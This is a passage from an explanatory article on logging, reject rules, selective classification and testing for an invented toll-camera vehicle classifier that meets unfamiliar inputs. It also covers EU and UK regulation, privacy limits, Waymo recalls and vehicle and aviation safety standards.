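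ETSI says operators should be able to restore a known good state. For the toll camera, this means keeping the old model with its detector, its threshold and a list of its training pictures by source. If the engineers later discover the orange pattern, they can return to the old version, remove those 20 pictures and train again. The version numbers in the log also show which bills to check.

### Record-keeping duties

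Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and allow deployers to monitor its operation. For most systems, the article does not list particular fields, so it requires neither an OOD score nor the image itself. Paragraph 3 covers only remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

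These duties do not apply yet. The amending law known as the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

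According to the National Law Review, the date for Annex III was previously 2 August 2026. Systems in service before the new dates come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Adding a sixth toll class looks more like a significant design change than routine retraining does, but an operator would need legal advice on either.

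A camera that only sorts vehicles for billing is probably not high-risk as a safety component. Under the Omnibus, a system has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. This excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or service efficiency. A camera that closes the barrier when it sees a pedestrian could count as a safety component, and police use of the pictures would need its own assessment.

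Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Omnibus kept this duty but replaced a planned binding template with guidance due by 2 September 2027. A log of unfamiliar inputs is an obvious source of data for this monitoring.

Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events over its lifetime, but it does not set how long to keep each record. Articles 19 and 26 cover retention. OWASP reads too much into Article 12 when it says the article expects record-keeping over several years.

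The UK guidance is broader but voluntary. The NCSC advises operators to retain flagged behaviour for audit and review it regularly. The government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice says operators "shall" log system and user actions, and should analyse the logs for anomalies and unexpected changes over time, including data drift and poisoning. It also tells developers to test a major update as a new version. The ETSI standard, which was developed from this code, requires an audit trail covering the system's operation and the management of its models and datasets. Unlike the AI Act, neither the code nor the standard limits these provisions to high-risk systems.

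### Limits on storing pictures

A toll camera picture may show a number plate and the people behind the windscreen, and a series of these pictures shows where someone travels. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, advises operators to log personal data only when strictly necessary. When they do log it, the guide advises them to anonymise or obscure it and follow privacy laws such as the UK GDPR.

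This conflicts with several uses of the log. Clerks need pictures to add labels, engineers need to know which pictures show the same vehicle, and the operator needs the plate to correct a bill. The random sample is especially hard to justify because it keeps pictures of 500 vehicles a day that gave nobody a reason for suspicion. The operator can't measure the missed errors without it, but that only justifies a sample as large as the estimate requires.

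Pseudonymisation resolves part of the conflict. The NCSC describes it as removing identifying information and keeping it separately. The system could replace each plate with a code that stays the same for that vehicle, so that engineers can still remove duplicates and limit sources. The code should depend on a secret key that the engineers don't have, because they could work out the plate from an ordinary hash. Current British plates have five letters and two digits, so there are at most about 1.2 billion combinations, and a computer can hash all of them in well under an hour to find the match.

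The system can also blur the plate and the windscreen in the stored picture, since a clerk can recognise a van without them. However, blurring might hide an attacker's pattern, so the operator could keep an unblurred copy for a short time and let only the people who investigate attacks see it.

An operator can keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The NCSC's 2022 edition suggests asking how long an operator may need to explain or defend an action, and whether the logs, the model or the training data would be enough to do so. For example, the toll operator could delete unselected pictures when the period for disputing a bill ends, but keep the scores and version numbers, without the plate, for longer. If the signature on a tamper-evident log covers the picture's hash instead of the picture, engineers can still verify the rest of the record after the picture is deleted.

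Pictures are harder to remove once they are in the training data. The NCSC describes a model as a representation of the data it was trained on, and attackers can sometimes extract parts of that data. Deleting a driver's picture from the log does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, so the operator should blur or crop pictures before training.

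## Setting the decision rule and testing it

Once the operator has an estimate of p, the chance that the model's answer is right, the choice between acting on the answer and handing the picture over depends on cost. Chow (1957) worked out the best choice for machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they were unsure of. For the toll camera, let E be the cost of a wrong bill, H the cost of sending a picture to a clerk, and r the share of pictures that clerks get wrong:

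expected cost of acting on the answer = (1 − p) × E

expected cost of a handover = H + r × E

The system should act on the answer when the first cost is lower, which means:

p > 1 − r − H/E

This is Chow's rule from earlier, with the cost of a rejection split into the clerk's time and mistakes. Suppose a wrong bill costs €5, a review costs €0.25, and clerks get 1 percent of pictures wrong. The cut-off is then 1 − 0.01 − 0.25/5 = 0.94.

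| Picture | p | Cost of acting | Cost of handover | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cars of a new model | 0.765 | €1.18 | €0.30 | Hand over |
| Same model after 100 error-free labels | 0.97 | €0.15 | €0.30 | Act |
| Same, with a 10% chance of an attack that costs €50 | – | €5.14 | €0.35 | Hand over |
| Average flagged picture | 0.976 | €0.12 | €0.30 | Act |

The third row assumes that the model is always wrong about an attack and that clerks miss 1 percent of attacks. With these costs, a handover costs less on average when the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.3 percent. In the invented traffic, that chance was 0.06 percent after a flag alone and 10 percent after a flag with one strong cue, so a handover becomes the better choice only once the cue is added.

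The last row uses the earlier estimate that the model misreads 130 of the day's 5,375 harmless flagged pictures. Reviewing them all would cost about €960 a day more than acting on the model's answers, so at these prices an OOD flag alone doesn't justify a handover. The clerks should see the flagged pictures with a low p, such as those with the highest OOD scores. If flagged pictures turn out to be much harder than ordinary ones, and the model misreads more than 6 percent of them, reviewing them all would save money.

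The cut-off rises with the cost of a wrong bill, from 0.74 at €1 to 0.985 at €50. At 0.74, the system could act on the first new cars. The cut-off never rises above 0.99 because clerks also make mistakes.

Chow also considered how to minimise the error rate for a fixed rejection rate. This suits a day of heavy snow, when the clerks can check only a fixed number of pictures. The system should then hand over the pictures with the lowest p, up to that number.

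### When p is uncertain

For a single picture, only the average estimate of p matters. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the model is right about 99 percent of a new group of cars, and a 10 percent chance that it is right about only 59 percent of them. The average is 0.95, so the expected cost of acting on one answer is €0.25, slightly less than the cost of a review.

The uncertainty matters when the group will come back. If 60 of these cars pass each day, there will be 1,800 in a month:

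| Plan for the month | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act on every answer | €450 |
| Review every picture | €540 |
| Review the first day's 60 pictures, then choose | About €150 |

A day of reviews is enough to tell the two cases apart, because the clerks would find about 25 errors in the bad case and probably none or one in the good case. If the operator already knew that p was exactly 0.95, they would learn nothing useful from the reviews, which would only add €3 to the bill.

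An operator may also prefer a cautious estimate to the average. In the bad case, acting on every answer would produce 738 wrong bills for owners of the same model, and the complaints could cost more than €5 each. The 0.97 in the first table is already cautious because it is the lower 95 percent bound after 100 error-free labels. This bound exceeds 0.94 only after at least 49 such labels.

### Rejecting errors and new classes under one rule

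Because p is the product of the chance that a vehicle has a toll class and the chance that the model picks the right one, it combines two kinds of doubt. If both factors are 0.96, each would pass a cut-off of 0.94 by itself, but p is 0.92, so the picture should go to a clerk.

Researchers study this combined problem as selective classification with OOD data, or SCOD. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that improving OOD detection often directly worsens performance on the combined task. The best method also depends on the share of OOD images, where they come from, and how serious each kind of error is.

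Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for the case in which all the probabilities are known. The system should reject an image x when:

a × [1 − maxᵢ P(y = i | x)] + b × p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar) > c

The weights a, b and c depend on how serious each kind of error is, the share of unfamiliar images and the number of rejections the operator can handle. The rule becomes Chow's rule when b = 0 and the earlier rule for rejecting unfamiliar images when a = 0.

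They also proved that any fixed threshold on the softmax output can conflict with the best rule. For example, if the five toll classes are equally likely for two pictures, the largest output is 20 percent for both, even if one vehicle almost certainly belongs to one of those classes and the other almost certainly doesn't.

The true density ratio is unknown, so Narasimhan and colleagues used existing OOD scores instead. With ImageNet as the familiar data, one version had the lowest combined risk on five of eight unfamiliar sets, but it did worse than the softmax baseline on ImageNet-O (0.378 compared with 0.325). Half of their test images were unfamiliar, far more than at the toll lane. Li, Sha and colleagues later compared methods on ImageNet and found the same approach slightly worse than the softmax baseline on both near and far novelties.

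*SCOD* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why such methods are unreliable. It proves that, without assumptions about the data, no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal rule from familiar images alone. It proposes also using an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images to learn the rule. A toll operator collects such a mixture every day. In tests by Narasimhan and colleagues, a similar approach often did best when the mixture contained the same kind of unfamiliar images as the test, but methods that used only familiar images often did better when the kinds differed.

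Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, avoid the division into familiar and unfamiliar images. They compare the images that the model gets right with the ones it gets wrong, whatever the reason for the error. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that the best score is the ratio of the two densities:

s(x) = p(x | right) / p(x | wrong)

Among rules that reject the same share of correct answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. The threshold also fits the cost rule, because multiplying the ratio by the overall odds of a correct answer gives p/(1 − p). For the toll pictures with the highest OOD scores, the overall odds are 0.765/0.235, or about 3.3. The cut-off of p = 0.94 corresponds to odds of 15.7, so the system should act only if the picture is at least about 4.8 times as typical of correct answers as of errors.

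To approximate the ratio, Heng and Soh measured how far an image's features lie from training images that the model classified correctly and from those it misclassified. They combined the difference with the gap between the two highest raw scores. These are the average shares of wrong answers among accepted ones, over all levels of coverage, on ImageNet and versions of it with changed appearance:

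| Score | CLIP model, seven test sets | EVA model, four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Gap between the two highest raw scores | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Best combination with distances | 5.0% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the gap between raw scores, which takes almost no extra computation. The distances helped less but could still be worth adding. A toll operator could calculate the distances from unfamiliar images that clerks have already checked.

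The newest evidence on combining scores is mixed. When Li, Sha and colleagues added the OOD score ReAct to a newer ImageNet network, DINOv3, the average risk fell by 13 percent on near novelties and 18 percent on far ones. The reduction on near novelties was larger than with the network described earlier. But *ShiftGuard* (2026), which used only familiar images, reports that confidence-based scores matched or beat those that added distances. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a comparison on medical images under changed conditions in which no score was always best. An operator could reasonably start with a simple confidence score and add an OOD score only if it reduces costs on the operator's own logged images.

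### Safeguards on accepted answers

An operator can act normally on the model's answer, call a clerk, or act on the answer in a way that makes errors less likely or less serious.

The system can also give a less specific answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) mentions work by Goren and colleagues on "hierarchical abstention", which gives up detail to answer more often. Suppose the earlier vehicle's outputs of 45 percent for van and 40 percent for car are accurate, and both classes pay the same toll. Acting on "van" would cost €2.75 on average if every wrong class led to a wrong bill. Acting on "car or van" costs €0.75 on average, which is still more than a review costs.

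Another option is to make the action reversible. Suppose the operator sends a notice with the vehicle class and a picture a week before charging the driver, and this reduces the average cost of an error to €1.50. If the notice costs S = €0.02, the cut-off becomes:

p > 1 − r − (H − S)/E = 1 − 0.01 − 0.23/1.50 ≈ 0.84

The system can now act on "car or van", which has a p of 0.85, but the first new cars, at 0.765, still need a review. Relying on people to correct errors works better for some errors than for others. A driver who is charged too much will probably object, but one who is charged too little has no reason to, and a haulier who is cheating won't. The operator should therefore measure how many errors people correct.

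A larger safety margin can help when the action is physical. If the camera's answer determines how long the barrier stays open, the system can keep it open longer for a flagged vehicle in case the vehicle is towing a trailer. A driverless car can slow down or leave more space. The margin must be large enough for the hazard. Waymo's driving software was recalled in May 2026 because its response to flooded roads was too weak. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, then slow down without stopping.

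### A towed pickup truck

An earlier Waymo recall shows that a harmless oddity can cause an error even when every object in the scene is familiar. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, approached a tow truck that was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the Waymo car's lane. The car struck the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and a second Waymo car struck the same pickup several minutes later.

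Nobody was hurt, and both contacts happened at low relative speeds, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The defective software might wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed at a persistent angle. Waymo (2024) attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), confirms that it covered 444 driving systems. Waymo updated all of them between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

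The recall report gives no cause beyond the wrong prediction, so it is unclear whether the software detected anything unusual. A detector that examined each vehicle separately might not have, since pickups and tow trucks are both common. The label "pickup truck" would also have been correct, even though the predicted motion was wrong. For a system that acts on predicted motion, p therefore has to be the chance that the motion prediction is right, and a p for the label cannot replace it, however well tested.

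The second collision also shows the limits of logging unfamiliar inputs for later. Another Waymo car collided with the same pickup within minutes of the first, but the first software update came nine days later. A fleet operator could use a faster temporary measure, such as telling nearby cars to keep well away from a vehicle involved in a collision. At the toll lane, the equivalent is to send every vehicle of a suspect type to a clerk as soon as one serious error is found.

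### Adapting the model during use

Retraining takes weeks, but a snowfall may be over in a day. Some systems therefore adapt while in use, without labels. A mild form adjusts how the network scales its features. Many networks subtract an average μ from each feature h and divide by its standard deviation σ:

(h − μ) / σ

Suppose a feature that helps to recognise trucks has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training data, and a typical truck has a value of 12, or +1 after scaling. If snow lowers every value by 4, the truck's value is 8 and its scaled value falls to −1, so the system may mistake it for a car. If the system recalculates the average from recent pictures, it gets 6, and the truck's scaled value is +1 again.

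The same correction can do harm when the traffic changes instead of the weather. If mostly trucks pass one night, the recent average might rise to 12. An ordinary truck then has a scaled value of 0 and looks less like a truck, although nothing was wrong with the original model.

A stronger form changes the network's weights to make it more confident about recent pictures, or trains it on its own answers. This can help if most of those answers are right. But if the network calls high-roof vans trucks, the method will reinforce that mistake. The network may also become more confident that tractors are trucks, since the method can't teach it that tractors have no toll class. Confidence then rises without any gain in accuracy, and an estimate of p based on the old relation between the two becomes too high. An attacker could exploit this by sending many similar vehicles through the lane.

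Like any other update, adaptation also invalidates earlier tests. The operator should keep an unchanged copy of the model, test both versions on a fixed set of labelled pictures, and return to the original if accuracy falls. The model should not adapt to suspected attacks or new classes. At the toll lane, a day's delay in billing does little harm, so handing over the snow pictures or holding the bills is usually safer than adapting the model.

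### Testing the whole policy

High accuracy and good novelty detection, measured separately, do not guarantee a good policy. Li, Sha and colleagues compared standard training with CutMix, which trains a network on images pasted together from two pictures. CutMix gave slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 and was better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar. But when the researchers counted accepted errors and accepted novelties together, the average risk on near novelties was higher with CutMix (0.247) than with standard training (0.199).

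The operator can test the complete policy by replaying logged pictures whose true labels are known. The replay should include the random sample of unflagged pictures, weighted as described earlier, and keep the original order so that the test shows when queues form. It should record three results:

- **Errors acted on:** wrong answers that led to a bill, including every bill for a vehicle without a toll class.
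- **Coverage:** the share of pictures on which the system acted on the model's answer.
- **Handover load:** the number of pictures sent to clerks, both on average and in the busiest hour.

Replaying old novelties can make the policy look too good if the engineers used the same novelties to set it up. They should therefore remove one whole kind of novelty at a time, such as all tractors, set the thresholds and estimate p without it, and then test on it. If the classifier trained on that kind, they also need to retrain it without those pictures. Removing a random tenth of all pictures isn't enough, because other tractors would remain. These are invented results, using the earlier costs of €5 per error and €0.30 per handover:

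| Kind held out | Pictures | Acted on | Errors acted on | Handed over | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New car models | 400 | 320 | 8 | 80 | €0.16 |
| High-roof vans | 200 | 150 | 90 | 50 | €2.33 |
| Farm tractors | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 | €3.12 |
| First snow | 10,000 | 7,000 | 140 | 3,000 | €0.16 |
| Total | 10,700 | 7,530 | 298 | 3,170 | €0.23 |

The average cost of €0.23 is lower than the €0.30 for reviewing every picture, but only because the 10,000 snow pictures lower the average. The policy fails badly on vans and tractors. The cost per picture is low for snow, but if all 100,000 pictures in a day showed snow, the system would hand over 30,000 of them, about five times as many as six clerks can check.

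The number of kinds of novelty tested matters as well as the number of pictures. If a policy passes the test on ten kinds, and future kinds resemble a random draw from the same source, up to 26 percent of future kinds could still make it fail (the 95 percent upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Adding thousands of pictures of one kind, such as snow, wouldn't lower that figure.

Engineers who compare many cut-offs on the same images will also tend to pick one that did well by chance. *ShiftGuard* allows for this with a stricter statistical bound when it compares several rules. With 250 labelled images, its combination of three signals could not certify an error rate of 5 percent. With 500 it could, but only at a much lower coverage than simpler scores, so a complicated rule may need more labelled images than an operator has.

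The estimates of p also need checking. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed that the error rate follows from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, if the probabilities are right. For example, if lowering the cut-off from 0.94 to 0.93 makes the system act on 1,000 more pictures, between 60 and 70 of those answers should be wrong. If clerks find 150 errors among them, the estimates of p are too high in that range.

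Replay works well at a toll lane because a different bill would not have changed what the camera saw. It is less informative for a driverless car. If the car had braked earlier behind the towed pickup under the new policy, it would have recorded different footage from then on, so engineers also need simulations and test-track trials.

### What safety standards ask for

Standards for vehicles and aircraft treat monitoring as one part of a broader safety case. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. According to *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles*, from the trade publication All About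 Industries, the evidence must come from several sources, including data, test results, runtime safeguards and monitoring in operation. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to an object detector in a vehicle.

The rules for aviation are not yet final. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, as the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) announced. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works together with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. An older EASA report on detecting other aircraft with cameras has a section on runtime monitoring and OOD detection.

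EASA's approach relies on an operational design domain, a description of the conditions engineers designed the system for. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that developers get little guidance on defining one. Neither framework is meant for toll cameras, but a toll operator could apply the idea by listing the camera types, weather, light and vehicle classes that the tests covered. A rain sensor, a clock and a camera's serial number can then show that a picture falls outside the tested conditions, even when its OOD score is low.

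### From findings to a response

The operator can read this table from the top and use the first row that fits. The numbers apply only to the invented toll camera and its costs.

| Finding | Response | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of an attack is above about 0.3%, for example after a flag and one strong cue | Send to a clerk and keep the evidence | Everything, but leave it out of training for now |
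| No toll class fits | Send to a clerk, who applies the tariff or refers the case to the toll authority | The picture, as a possible new class |
| A toll class fits, and p is above 0.94 | Charge the toll | All flagged pictures and a random sample of the rest |
| p is between 0.84 and 0.94, and errors are easy to reverse | Send a notice first, then charge the toll | The notice and any correction |
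| p is low or unknown, and the same kind of vehicle keeps coming | Send to clerks until at least 49 randomly chosen pictures show no error, then estimate p again | The labels and the conditions |
| p is low or unknown, and the vehicle is a rare one | Send to a clerk | The picture and the clerk's answer |
| A clerk is needed, but the queue is full | Open the barrier and bill later, starting with the pictures that have the lowest p | The delay and the reason for it |
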